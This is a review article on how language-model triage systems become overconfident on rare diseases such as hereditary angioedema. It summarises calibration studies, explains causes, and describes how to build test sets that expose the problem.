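# Overconfidence of language-model triage systems on rare diseases, and how to detect it

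## Triage, rare diseases and what overconfidence means

Triage is the first sorting of patients. Nurses, general practitioners and emergency physicians decide how soon a person needs care, which kind of doctor should see them, and whether to consider an unusual explanation, often in minutes and with little information. Researchers are now testing large language models on this work. These programs learn from very large amounts of text, and they can read a written description of a patient and write advice.

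Rare diseases are hard for language-model triage systems. Each disease appears rarely in the text a model learned from, and many begin with symptoms that common illnesses also cause. The person checking the answer has also seldom seen the disease. Some errors are therefore unavoidable, but an error does less harm if the system marks the answer as doubtful, because someone may then look again. An overconfident system assigns high confidence to answers that are often wrong, which makes a second look less likely.

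### Three decisions called triage

Most people use "triage" to mean rating how urgently a patient needs care. Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale on which level 1 calls for an immediate life-saving intervention and level 5 means that treatment can safely wait. Rating a patient's urgency too low is called under-triage and can kill the patient. Rating it too high, called over-triage, wastes staff time and lengthens the queue. *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* (Gaber, Shaik and colleagues, 2025) reports that trauma systems aim for at most 5% under-triage but tolerate up to 35% over-triage.

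Mistaking hereditary angioedema for an allergic reaction can be fatal. This inherited condition causes attacks of swelling in the limbs, gut or airway. The swelling resembles an allergic reaction, but the usual allergy drugs (antihistamines, corticosteroids, epinephrine) do not work on it. *Consequences of Misdiagnosed and Mismanaged Hereditary Angioedema Laryngeal Attacks* (Moldovan, Bara and colleagues, 2018) describes four patients in Romania who suffocated between 20 minutes and 11 hours after the airway began to swell. One was an 11-year-old boy who had been diagnosed at seven. A local hospital treated him for allergy, although his mother told the doctor that those drugs had failed before, and he stopped breathing three hours after admission. *The International/Canadian hereditary angioedema guideline* (Betschel, Binkley and colleagues, 2026) cites a mortality of 31.4% among undiagnosed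 patients and 1.33% among diagnosed ones. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, since an undiagnosed case may come to light only because of a death in the family, but it is hard to doubt that mortality is higher among undiagnosed patients.

A slower example is thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura, a clotting disorder that needs urgent plasma exchange. *Deleterious neurological impact of diagnostic delay in immune-mediated thrombotic thrombocytopenic purpura*, a review of 38 patients at one hospital, found that 18 were diagnosed more than a day after their first hospital visit. Of those 18, 67% had strokes, seizures or altered mental states, compared with 30% of the rest. The patients diagnosed late also had less typical blood results at the start, so the delay may not explain the whole difference.

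Specialty triage decides which clinic sees the patient. In Britain, the Netherlands and Canada, a general practitioner usually makes that choice. *Initial-Visit Specialty Triage in Rare Diseases Using Large Language Models* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that in China, where patients can go straight to a hospital, a triage nurse or intake physician makes it. A mistake at this stage tends to delay diagnosis by months. Among 1,216 patients in a Spanish registry, *Diagnostic Process in Rare Diseases* identified a wait of more than six months for referral as the largest contributor to delayed diagnosis. Patients who saw more than ten specialists also had more delay, though the many appointments could be a result of a long search as well as a cause of it.

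The remaining decision is whether to suspect a rare disease at all. When clinicians fail to suspect one, nobody records the omission. The targeted tests then never start, which Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identify in *RareLens* as a major source of delay. A confident false alarm leads to needless testing and counselling, sometimes for relatives too (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026, *One Score, Two Decisions*). Emergency staff have little research to help them decide when to suspect a rare disease. In *Common features of rare disease patients in the emergency department*, Pflock, Mücke and colleagues (2025) searched for studies on eight treatable rare diseases and could use only 18 of 4,732 articles, none of which covered two of the eight diseases.

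### How rare, how many, how long

Legal definitions of a rare disease differ. The European Union's 1999 regulation on medicines for rare diseases sets the limit at no more than 1 in 2,000 people. The United States sets it at fewer than 200,000 patients in the country, and Japan at fewer than 50,000.

Prevalence still varies by a factor of several hundred or more among diseases below such limits, so researchers sort them into the prevalence classes used by Orphanet, a 37-country database of rare diseases. *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019) placed 3,585 diseases in these classes. The disease counts below for the two rarest classes are calculated from the published percentages.

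| Orphanet class | Diseases | Share of all rare-disease patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 in 10,000 | 149 | 77–81% |
| 1–9 in 100,000 | 241 | nearly all the rest |
| 1–9 in 1,000,000 | about 165 | under 2%, together with the class below |
| below 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3,030 | see above |

The two rarest classes in the table together make up the ultra-rare diseases, those affecting fewer than 1 person in 100,000. Hereditary angioedema, at about 1 in 50,000, is rare but not ultra-rare. The choice of sampling method can skew a test of a triage system, because conditions that almost nobody has make up most of a sample drawn evenly across diseases but very little of one drawn evenly across patients.

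The common estimate that rare diseases affect 3.5% to 5.9% of the population, or 263 to 446 million people, comes from the same analysis. Where Orphanet gave only a prevalence class for a disease, Nguengang Wakap and colleagues used the lower edge of the class for the minimum total and the upper edge for the maximum. The range therefore reflects the width of the classes, not a statistical margin of error. They left out rare cancers, infections and poisonings, and about a third of the remaining diseases had no usable figure, so the true share is probably higher. They meant their estimate to replace an older one of 6% to 8%, which they traced to American publications that gave no analysis for it. *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet* (2026) gives 3.7% to 5.9%, but it uses the same database, so it adds little independent support.

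Papers in this literature often cite two other figures, an average of 4.7 years to a diagnosis and 73% of patients misdiagnosed at least once. Both come from *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays* (Faye, Crocione and colleagues, 2024), which reports a 2022 survey of 6,507 people in 41 European countries. Delays varied widely. Half of the respondents had a diagnosis within about nine months of their first symptoms, while a quarter waited more than five years. The survey also counted patients as misdiagnosed if a professional neglected their symptoms or attributed them to psychological causes. Recruitment ran partly through patient organisations and Facebook advertisements, which may have over-represented people with difficult experiences, but the survey excluded everyone who still had no diagnosis. *Diagnostic delay in rare diseases in the Campania region*, based on a regional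 registry of 7,909 Italian patients, reports a mean delay of 3.4 years, with 46% waiting longer than one year.

The survey's most relevant finding for triage is that 4.3 of the 4.7 years fell after the patient had first seen a professional. Faye and colleagues also found no significant difference in delay between diseases above and below 1 in 100,000. That threshold matters much more for language models. Jiang and colleagues found that the models' accuracy drops steeply below it.

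### One patient through the pipeline

Suppose a 24-year-old woman with undiagnosed hereditary angioedema comes to an emergency department with swollen lips, a hoarse voice and a tight throat, but no hives. She has had bouts of stomach pain every few weeks since she was twelve, and they continued after a surgeon removed her appendix. Her father also has episodes of swelling. The antihistamine she took this morning did not help.

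She is invented, but her history is typical of hereditary angioedema. About half of the 81 patients in *A Germany-wide survey study on the patient journey* had received a wrong diagnosis, most often appendicitis or allergy. *Could it be hereditary angioedema?* opens with the case of a real woman whose symptoms began at age 7. Her appendix was removed at 12 and her womb at 38, and she reached a specialist centre at 53, after reading about the disease in the press.

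A triage system can't use anything the nurse leaves out of the note. Many systems then reduce the note to phenotype terms, which are standardised names for findings from the Human Phenotype Ontology. Here the terms might be angioedema, hoarseness and abdominal pain, with no obvious term for the failed antihistamine or the information about the father. *A Specialized Large Language Model for Clinical Reasoning and Diagnosis* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists treatment response, family history and the course of the illness among the things that extraction misses. The paper's own model ranked the right disease first in 68% of cases when given full hospital records, and in 19% when given phenotype terms alone. Losing this information matters because recurrent symptoms and a family history are among the few features that Pflock and colleagues found in common among emergency patients with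 rare diseases.

Extraction can also discard uncertainty. "Tight throat" may mean difficulty breathing or difficulty swallowing. If the program passes on only one of these terms without recording the uncertainty, every later step treats the guess as a finding.

Next, either a language model or a phenotype ranker lists candidate diseases. A phenotype ranker is a conventional program that scores diseases by how well their known profiles match the findings. Suppose the list contains allergic reaction, drug-induced swelling and insect sting, but not the correct disease. A high score for the top candidate then means only that it ranked above two other wrong answers.

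Last, the system issues a recommendation with a confidence value, such as "allergic reaction, 90%; treat as allergy". That value may have no basis, because a language model generates it the same way it generates the rest of its text, without counting how often similar answers were right. The value also varies between models. When Chen and colleagues had several models score the same patients for rare-disease risk, two models typically gave the same score in fewer than 20% of cases. And if the screen shows only "treat as allergy", the nurse can't tell a 55% recommendation from a 95% one, even when the value is well founded.

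### Wrong level, right order

A system is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy. If it gives ten diagnoses, each at 90% confidence, about nine should be right. If only four are right, the system is overconfident by 50 percentage points.

A single wrong answer can't show that a triage system is overconfident, because a calibrated system is also wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence. Detecting overconfidence requires a group of answers known to be right or wrong, and the result depends on which cases are in the group. A system that answers ten rare cases with 90% confidence and gets only four right is overconfident on those cases. But if they are pooled with 990 common cases, also answered with 90% confidence, of which 896 are right, the system has 900 right answers in 1,000 and looks perfectly calibrated.

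Discrimination is a separate quality, which measures how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones, whatever its overall level. If the four right answers in the example had 93% confidence and the six wrong ones 88%, the average would still be 90% and the accuracy 40%. The system would be as overconfident as before, but its ranking would be perfect. A hospital that knew this could accept every answer above 90% and send the rest to a doctor. A nurse who sees one patient and the figure 88% has no way of knowing that, for this system, 88% means the answer is wrong. By contrast, a system that gives all ten answers 40% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose among them.

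Real models can give confidence scores that are well ordered but at the wrong level. Jiang and colleagues found that one model's stated confidence on ultra-rare diseases was far too high, although its discrimination reached 0.90, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

When a system has low confidence, it can abstain, which means declining to give a conclusion, or escalate, which means sending the case to a clinician for decision. A system that abstains without escalating leaves the woman with the tight throat in the waiting room. A system that escalates can still share its output. In the design Jiang and colleagues propose, the clinician receives the list of candidates for a deferred patient, but without the mark of confidence.

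### Sure of what?

"Allergic reaction" is the wrong diagnosis for this woman. She would still be seen at once, because allergic swelling of the airway is also an emergency, and she might later be referred to an allergist, who may well recognise the disease. But the diagnosis also stops clinicians from suspecting a rare disease and leads them to inject the wrong drug. Whether it counts as an error therefore depends on which decision is being assessed.

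When the phenotype ranker of Jiang and colleagues was confident and wrong, 73% of its errors were near misses that still pointed to the gene responsible, and so to the right laboratory test. They warn against taking too much comfort from this. In seven of the fifteen near misses, the ranker had confused a dominant disorder with a recessive one, so the family would have received the right test but incorrect advice about future children. Specialty triage allows more correct answers, because a disease that affects several organs can have several suitable clinics, and Song and colleagues accepted any of them.

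A correct diagnosis, in turn, does not guarantee correct triage. Three of the four Romanian patients who suffocated already had theirs.

A confidence figure therefore has to specify which decision it refers to. Gaber and colleagues tested models that are now old on 2,000 emergency cases, scoring urgency, specialty and diagnosis on the same cases. With vital signs included, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the exact urgency level in 64% of cases, at least one matching specialty in 89% and at least one matching diagnosis in 82%. Part of the spread comes from the scoring, which was strict for urgency and lenient for the other two. The same model had also generated the reference specialties, and clinicians checked only some of them. But when accuracies differ this much, a single "90% sure" beside the whole recommendation cannot be calibrated for all three.

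## How often models are confidently wrong on rare diseases, and why

Studies of rare-disease diagnosis usually measure language models' accuracy but not their confidence, so researchers know more about how often the models are wrong than about how confident they are when wrong. In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues measured accuracy and confidence, comparing rare diseases with even rarer ones. Their evidence is the most direct, although it concerns diagnosis rather than triage.

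### Accuracy falls, confidence barely moves

Jiang and colleagues drew 2,000 patient records at random from the Phenopacket Store, a public collection of 10,374 published cases, and sorted the diagnoses by Orphanet prevalence class. Each record lists a patient's phenotype terms and confirmed diagnosis. An ultra-rare disease was the diagnosis for 939 patients. Others had "less-rare" diseases, which affect at least 1 person in 100,000, and the rest had diseases whose prevalence Orphanet does not document.

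Each model received only the phenotype terms. It listed five diagnoses ranked by likelihood, with a stated confidence for each, and a program matched the names to a catalogue of genetic diseases. Recall@1, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis comes first, was lower on ultra-rare diseases in all sixteen configurations.

| Models | Recall@1, less-rare | Recall@1, ultra-rare |
|---|---|---|
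| Eight small open-weight models | 7.2–40.6% | 0.7–4.6% |
| Five models specialised in medicine | 35.6–46.9% | 3.6–7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.5% | 15.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning off | 48.2% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, reasoning on | 49.5% | 22.4% |

Anyone can download open-weight models, and a hospital could run the eight small ones on its own computers. DeepSeek-V4 is far larger, and the extra size helped most on the ultra-rare diseases, but its best configuration was still wrong on more than three-quarters of them. The table overstates the benefit of reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering), because the model returned no usable answer for 90 of the harder cases with reasoning on. On the cases that both settings answered, reasoning added 1.9 percentage points.

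Accuracy falls most steeply among the rarest diseases. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the largest of the eight small models, ranked the right disease first (Recall@1) in 45.8% of cases for diseases affecting 1 to 9 people in 100,000, 18.2% for those affecting 1 to 9 in a million, and 0.4% for those affecting fewer than 1 in a million. Overall, the small models' accuracy fell 9-fold to 25-fold when averaged over patients, but 2-fold to 6-fold when averaged over diseases. The two averages differ because a few well-known diseases dominate the less-rare group.

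For the same Qwen model, Jiang and colleagues report an expected calibration error (ECE, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.42 on less-rare diseases and 0.73 on ultra-rare ones. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Under that assumption, adding the accuracies (41% and 4%) to the ECEs gives an average confidence of roughly 83% on less-rare diseases and 77% on ultra-rare ones. So accuracy fell by about 36 points and confidence by perhaps 6. The estimate is rough because the ECE calculation accepted close matches between disease names, while the accuracies required the exact disease. The model was badly overconfident even on the less-rare diseases, and more so on the ultra-rare ones.

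A small study with real patients also found high confidence in wrong answers. Ilić, Marić and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Diagnosis of Skeletal Dysplasias in Pediatric Patients*, gave GPT-4 and a 2024 DeepSeek model written descriptions of 45 children with inherited disorders of bone and cartilage growth. Each model named three possible diagnoses and rated its confidence in each from 1 to 5. For the 21 children with the more common disorders, GPT-4 included the right diagnosis in 86% of cases and DeepSeek in 81%. For the 24 children with the rarest disorders, GPT-4 did so in 42% of cases and DeepSeek in 50%. Two human specialists, who agreed on a joint answer, scored 86% on the more common disorders and 79% on the rarest.

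On a scale of 1 to 5, the models in that study rated their confidence at an average of 4.03 (GPT-4) and 4.45 (DeepSeek) when they were wrong, against 4.77 and 4.83 when they were right. The difference was statistically significant, so the ratings carried some information, but a doctor who sees "4 out of 5" is unlikely to read it as a warning. The specialists' average confidence when wrong was 4.63, higher than either model's, although they made far fewer errors. Because these ratings are not probabilities, they can't be used to calculate a calibration error.

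### Repeating the wrong specialty

The July 2026 study by Song and colleagues is closer to triage. They asked 14 models which of 30 specialties a patient with a rare disease should see first. The 629 cases came from five datasets: 78 published case reports, three sets adapted from the public collection RareBench, and 100 cases described mainly by facial features. The researchers removed findings that a clinician could not obtain at a first visit. Two clinical reviewers then agreed on which specialties were acceptable for each case, and they often accepted more than one.

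Each model answered every case five times. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate, at 71.4%, and the weakest model scored 43.8%. According to the published counts, neurology was an acceptable answer in at least 279 of the 629 cases, so a program that always answered "neurology" would have scored at least 44%, about the same as the weakest model. On the largest dataset, it would have scored 70%.

The study did not record stated confidence, but it did record consistency, the share of the five runs on each case that gave the model's most frequent answer. Claude Opus 4.5's consistency was 96.5%, so only 3.5% of its runs departed from its usual answer. Since 28.6% of all its runs were wrong, at least 25.1% were both wrong and the usual answer. These runs made up at least 88% of its errors. Someone who asked the model again to check a doubtful referral would nearly always have got the same wrong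 specialty. Song and colleagues used a setting that keeps random variation in the output low, which explains part of this consistency.

On the 78 published case reports, the models averaged 59.8%, three registered nurses 49.1%, and three computer science graduates without medical training 45.7%. The nurses had routine triage experience but no special training in rare diseases. They scored less than four points higher than the graduates, which suggests that the task is hard for any non-specialist and that beating the nurses is a modest achievement. Some of the reports may also have been in the models' training data.

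Reasoning did not help in this study. Qwen3-30B scored 69.3% without reasoning and 43.8% with it, and the three reasoning models averaged almost ten points less than the other eleven. Three models are too few for a general conclusion, but buyers can't assume that a reasoning version is safer for triage.

### Other datasets, other accuracies

*Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 studies covering 39,529 cases. The pooled Recall@1, the share of cases in which a model ranked the correct diagnosis first, was 43.3%, but results varied so much between studies that this average predicts little about any one system. Recall@1 averaged 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store and 52.0% on RareBench. Among diseases with a known prevalence, 53% of those in the Phenopacket Store affect fewer than 1 person in a million, compared with 29%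 in RareBench.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues chose it after their planned comparisons did not explain the disagreement, and the Phenopacket Store average is based on two results from overlapping sets of patients. The researchers could find a prevalence class for only about half of the Phenopacket Store diseases. They rated every result in the analysis at high risk of bias, most often because the models could have seen the test cases during training. Most of the results came from GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and none of the studies followed new patients in a clinic.

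Triage systems have to work with little information. Wang, Yang and Guo (2026), in *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models*, examined how this affects accuracy. They used 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a very common lung disease, and 28 of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that damages cartilage. Four Chinese models each named three candidate diagnoses from the patient's history, then gave a final diagnosis after receiving the examination and test results.

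From the history alone, the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in 82% to 89% of cases of the common disease and 7% to 36% of cases of the rare one. Adding test results changed accuracy little for the common disease but raised the best model's accuracy on the rare one from 36% to 79%. The history-only stage is closer to triage, and at that stage every model left the rare disease out of its three candidate diagnoses in more than half of the rare-disease cases. Results from one common and one rare disease can't be generalized to all others, and these two also differ in how many organs they affect.

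*RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a much larger collection, found similar results. GPT-4o, the best of ten models, ranked the right disease first in 33.1% of the 49,760 cases presented before the confirming tests and 64.2% of the 22,901 cases with complete information. A developer who tests a triage system on complete records will probably overestimate its accuracy on patients who haven't yet had those tests.

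### Stronger systems and better-behaved confidence

Some systems do much better. *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2025) describes DeepRare, which gives a language model tools to extract phenotype terms, search for medical knowledge and look up similar cases. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that DeepRare ranked the right diagnosis first in 64.4% of 163 difficult cases, while five experienced doctors with the same information averaged 54.6%. But Nguyen and colleagues report that its accuracy ranged from 73% on one public dataset to 29% on another.

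Language models can outperform clinicians and still be wrong most of the time. The Undiagnosed Diseases Network is an American programme for patients whose illness earlier doctors could not explain. VUMC News' *AI tools could shorten ‘diagnostic odyssey’ for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports that two language models found the diagnosis for 13.3% and 10.0% of such patients, compared with 5.6% in past clinical review. This is a gain for patients who had run out of options, but to be calibrated on these cases, either model would have to state an average confidence near 10%.

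*Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that month, in which Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before committing to a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, MAI-DxO was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These results are good reason to doubt the assumption, based on older studies, that AI fails on difficult diagnoses. However, these accuracy figures don't show how well confidence tracks accuracy, and a very hard case need not involve a rare disease.

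Not every model is overconfident. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance examinations. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident, with 82.8% accuracy, an average stated confidence of 80.9%, and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.04. GPT-4o was overconfident by 12.5 percentage points. Mistral-7B, a small model, was overconfident by 49 points, with 98.7% confidence and accuracy near 50%. Adding warnings to the questions that clinical details might be missing hardly changed any model's confidence.

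Tahermazandarani and colleagues then replaced the correct option in every question with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose that option only 19.2% of the time and picked a wrong answer the other 80.8%. Its average confidence fell to 69.1%, but it still went from 2 points underconfident to 50 points overconfident. GPT-4o chose the new option more often, in 38.2% of questions, but it was also more confident, at 86.3%.

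Exam questions are not rare-disease cases, and the wording of the new option was slightly unfair because a question may give all the information needed even when the list lacks the answer. But the situation closely resembles that of the woman with hereditary angioedema, whose list of candidates lacked the right disease. Good calibration on questions with a correct option does not carry over to a list without one, and a rare disease is the kind of answer most likely to be missing. None of these studies reports calibration on rare diseases for the strongest models of late 2026, so a hospital that wants to use one of those models will have to measure its calibration.

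### Too few examples

The simplest explanation for the errors is that models' training text contains too little about each rare disease. Kalai and Vempala (2024) formalize this idea in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, that can't be inferred from other facts. Some of these facts appear many times in the training text, some once, and some never.

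Their argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result in which the share of observations that have appeared exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the statements of people's birthdays in the training text appear only once, the chance that the next such statement will be new is about 20%. A model whose output probabilities match the world must therefore give about 20% of its probability to birthday statements it was not trained on. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the far more numerous false ones, so nearly all the new birthdays it produces are wrong. This makes its rate of false statements close to the share of facts that appear only once in training, however good the model is in other ways.

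A disease known from a single case report partly resembles such a fact, but a doctor can sometimes infer the symptoms of a new genetic disease from what the gene does or from related diseases, and a model may be able to do this too. The theorem also explains errors but not overconfidence, because it applies to models whose output probabilities are well calibrated, and such a model could in principle give its doubtful answers low confidence.

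Experiments support the link between training examples and accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues describe MINT, a model with extra training on rare-disease cases. On new patients, it was right in 47.6% of cases when its training set included the disease and in 7.0% when it did not. A comparison system that looked up information in outside sources reached 13.8% on the diseases missing from MINT's training set. This evidence is unusually clear because the developers knew which diseases the extra training covered, whereas outsiders can't see the training text of most commercial models.

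Jiang and colleagues doubt that missing knowledge is the main problem, but their evidence does not rule it out. They gave the same phenotype terms to a phenotype ranker, which found 25.6% of the ultra-rare diseases, more than any of the language models. From this they conclude that the evidence was in the input and the models failed to use it. The ranker's result shows that the terms are informative to a program whose database holds a profile of every disease, but the language models may never have learned those profiles. The 25.6% is also uncertain, because the same person wrote many of the patient records and disease profiles, and a stricter control for this overlap reduces it to 5.2%.

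### Sensible priors and neglected clues

A model trained mostly on text about common diseases will tend to suggest them, which is often reasonable. Suppose 1,000 patients come to emergency departments with the same swelling and history, and 990 have an allergic reaction while 10 have hereditary angioedema. A system that answers "allergic reaction, 99%" for all of them is perfectly calibrated. But a researcher who looked only at the 10 patients with hereditary angioedema would find that the system was 99% confident and wrong every time.

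Some of the overconfidence in rare-disease tests must come from how researchers select patients, which is by a diagnosis that the system does not know in advance. Ultra-rare diseases made up 47% of the sample used by Jiang and colleagues but affect under 2% of people with rare diseases. A model with realistic expectations about which diseases are common would look overconfident on such a sample. Patient selection is a weaker explanation for the ECE of 0.42 on the less-rare diseases, because such a model would favour those over the ultra-rare ones.

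Favouring common diseases is a fault when a model keeps to a common diagnosis even though the patient's findings point elsewhere. Wang and colleagues looked for this in the 55 wrong final diagnoses in cases of relapsing polychondritis. Two raters found 61 errors in the models' reasoning. In 9 of them, the model identified a clue to the rare disease but still chose a common one. The most frequent error, with 21 instances, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that should have ruled a diagnosis out. In another 14, the model failed to recognise a specific feature of the disease.

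The woman in the emergency department has no hives, and an antihistamine did not help her. A system that ignores this negative evidence can stay at "allergic reaction, 90%" even if it has no preference for common diseases. Doctors make a similar mistake, called premature closure, when they stop looking after finding a plausible diagnosis. The counts from Wang and colleagues are small, though, and one weak model produced almost half of the errors involving negative evidence. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it reached its answer.

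### Rewards for guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) attribute models' tendency to guess rather than express doubt to the way developers train and grade them. Limited training data and a bias toward common diseases don't explain this tendency. Most of the well-known tests they examined give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than abstaining, so developers who compete on such tests end up favouring models that guess.

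One proposal is to tell the model in advance how confident it must be to answer, and to deduct points for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the required confidence. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with a 60% chance of being right would then average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it would score better by abstaining. At exactly 75%, answering and abstaining both average zero, and above 75% answering scores better.

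Rare-disease researchers grade models the way Kalai and colleagues criticise. Recall@1 gives no credit for abstaining, and Nguyen and colleagues accepted only studies that reported recall@1. A developer who tunes a system to score well in these studies has no reason to teach it to abstain. The experiment with the missing options also fits the theory, and Tahermazandarani and colleagues themselves suggest that training on questions with a correct answer leads models to prefer answering.

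But a model can guess and still report low confidence, as GPT-5 did to some extent. It picked a wrong option more often than GPT-4o did when the right one was missing, but it gave a wrong answer with more than 80% confidence on only 18.6% of the questions, compared with 42.8% for GPT-4o and 82.8% for the small model Llama-3-8B. Grading that rewards guesses is therefore a better explanation for why models answer than for why they report high confidence.

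Later stages of training may account for more of the inflated confidence. Kalai and colleagues note that GPT-4's internal probabilities matched its accuracy closely after it had learned from text, but less closely after further training turned it into an assistant. These are the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, and the confidence it states in writing can behave differently. Still, the finding fits the Qwen model of Jiang and colleagues, whose stated confidence was well ordered but far too high.

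### Prevalence or publications?

If models fail on rare diseases because they were trained on too little text about them, accuracy should depend more on the number of publications about a disease than on the number of patients. The two usually go together, but not always, and researchers disagree about which one causes the drop in accuracy. *RareArena* sorted its diseases by Orphanet prevalence and, according to Jiang and colleagues, found that accuracy was no lower for the rarer ones. Accuracy rose instead with the number of times a disease appears in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers.

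Jiang and colleagues answer that *RareArena* takes its cases from published reports, which are part of the literature that models learn from. An ultra-rare disease can be well represented in that literature if it has many reports, even if few people have it, so the collection can't show how prevalence affects models' performance in a clinic. This is a good objection, but it also applies to their own work, because the Phenopacket Store consists of published cases too.

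They also tried to separate the two influences. They could not see the training text, so they used the number of cases of each disease in the Phenopacket Store as a proxy for how much has been written about it. Averaged by disease, accuracy was 15.9 points higher for less-rare diseases than for ultra-rare ones. The gap was still 15.1 points when they compared only diseases with the same number of cases, and 16.9 points when they paired each less-rare disease with an ultra-rare one that had a similar number of cases. All seven models they checked showed a gap under both methods.

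The number of cases is a weak substitute, however, because a single curator account created 98.7% of the records. The count may reflect that curator's choices more than the amount of published text. The paired comparison had only 13 pairs and could not have reliably detected a gap much below 12 points. Jiang and colleagues accept that they have not isolated an effect of prevalence.

Nguyen and colleagues compared RareBench with MAC Medline, a collection with one published case for each of 301 diseases. The best language models without extra tools scored 32% to 46% on RareBench and 16% to 20% on MAC Medline. Prevalence can't explain that difference, because about 30% of the diseases in each collection affect fewer than 1 person in a million. RareBench often has many patients with the same disease, so a few familiar diseases can raise a model's score.

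Publication frequency seems a more plausible direct cause than prevalence, since language models learn from text. Prevalence would then matter mostly because doctors write less about diseases they seldom see. The evidence does not settle the question, so anyone testing a triage system should record both the prevalence class and the number of publications for every disease in the test. An ultra-rare disease with hundreds of papers may be easier for a model than a less rare one with ten, and sorting cases by prevalence alone would hide the model's difficulty with the less rare disease.

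## Assembling test cases that reveal the problem

Most public collections of rare-disease cases were built to test diagnosis, and their compilers usually worked from records written after the diagnosis was known. If a hospital tests a triage system on one of these collections, the accuracy it measures may be far from the system's accuracy on the hospital's own patients. To avoid this, the hospital has to make several decisions about its test cases before it runs a model.

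### Write the answer key first

The testers first choose one decision to test (urgency, specialty, or whether to investigate a rare disease) and list every acceptable answer for each case. To test all three, they need three separate answer keys. For the woman with the tight throat, "allergic reaction, treat at once, refer to an allergist" would pass on urgency and specialty but fail on whether to investigate a rare disease.

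The number of answers the key accepts for each case can have a large effect on the score. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested a consumer health tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The tool read short written cases (vignettes) and chose one of four urgency levels for each. It matched the physicians in 66% of responses where they accepted only one level, and in 96% where they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The cases differed too, so the wider key doesn't explain the whole gap, but a pooled accuracy would hide how many of the cases were hard to get wrong. Testers should fix the key before the first run, because they can raise the score as far as they like by widening it after reading the answers.

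At least two clinicians should label each case independently, and the test set should keep their individual labels as well as the agreed one. If the clinicians disagreed about what to do, an apparent error by the system may only be a difference of opinion.

### Choose the patients

A random sample of rare-disease patients would contain hardly any ultra-rare cases, so testers need to draw a set number from each Orphanet prevalence class and report the results for each class separately. They can then weight the classes to estimate accuracy in a particular clinic.

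Diseases without a documented prevalence need a separate group. When Jiang and colleagues used the Phenopacket Store, only 372 of its 780 diseases had a documented prevalence class. Counting the rest as less-rare would have lowered the language models' accuracy on less-rare diseases from roughly 40% to about 19%, making the drop on ultra-rare diseases look half as large.

A test set of a given size is more informative when its patients have different diseases, because a system tends to get all patients with the same disease right or all of them wrong. Jiang and colleagues estimated that their 939 ultra-rare patients, who shared 207 diagnoses, were equivalent to only 268 to 322 independent cases for evaluating their phenotype ranker. Testers with the budget for more cases should usually add new diseases rather than more patients with diseases already in the set.

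A test set of only rare-disease patients can't reveal false alarms, because a system that answered "suspect a rare disease" every time would score 100% on it. For this reason, *RareLens* (Chen et al.) treats including patients without a rare disease as a requirement, and they make up 73% of its 157,525 cases.

The most informative of these patients are the ones who resemble the rare cases. For hereditary angioedema, that means people whose swelling is caused by an allergic reaction or a drug side effect. *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes a comparison of this kind, drawn from the records of Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. It has 60 patients covering 13 rare diseases and 467 patients with common diseases that cause similar findings. A late-2023 version of GPT-4 ranked the right disease first in 46.1% of these cases. But the model chose from a list of the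 77 possible diseases, including the 13 rare ones, and the single accuracy figure does not separate missed rare diseases from false alarms. A triage test should omit the list and report both kinds of error.

Rare and common cases should also come from the same source. If the rare ones come from journals and the common ones from hospital notes, a model may be able to tell them apart by writing style.

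### Stop the record at first contact

Testers should delete any finding that the nurse or doctor could not have known at the first visit, because later findings can make the disease easier to identify. In *RareLens*, Chen and colleagues divided each case into visits. The first visit contains the patient's age, sex, history and physical examination, and the follow-up adds laboratory and imaging results. GPT-5 ranked the right disease first in 57.1% of cases at the first visit and 81.0% at the follow-up.

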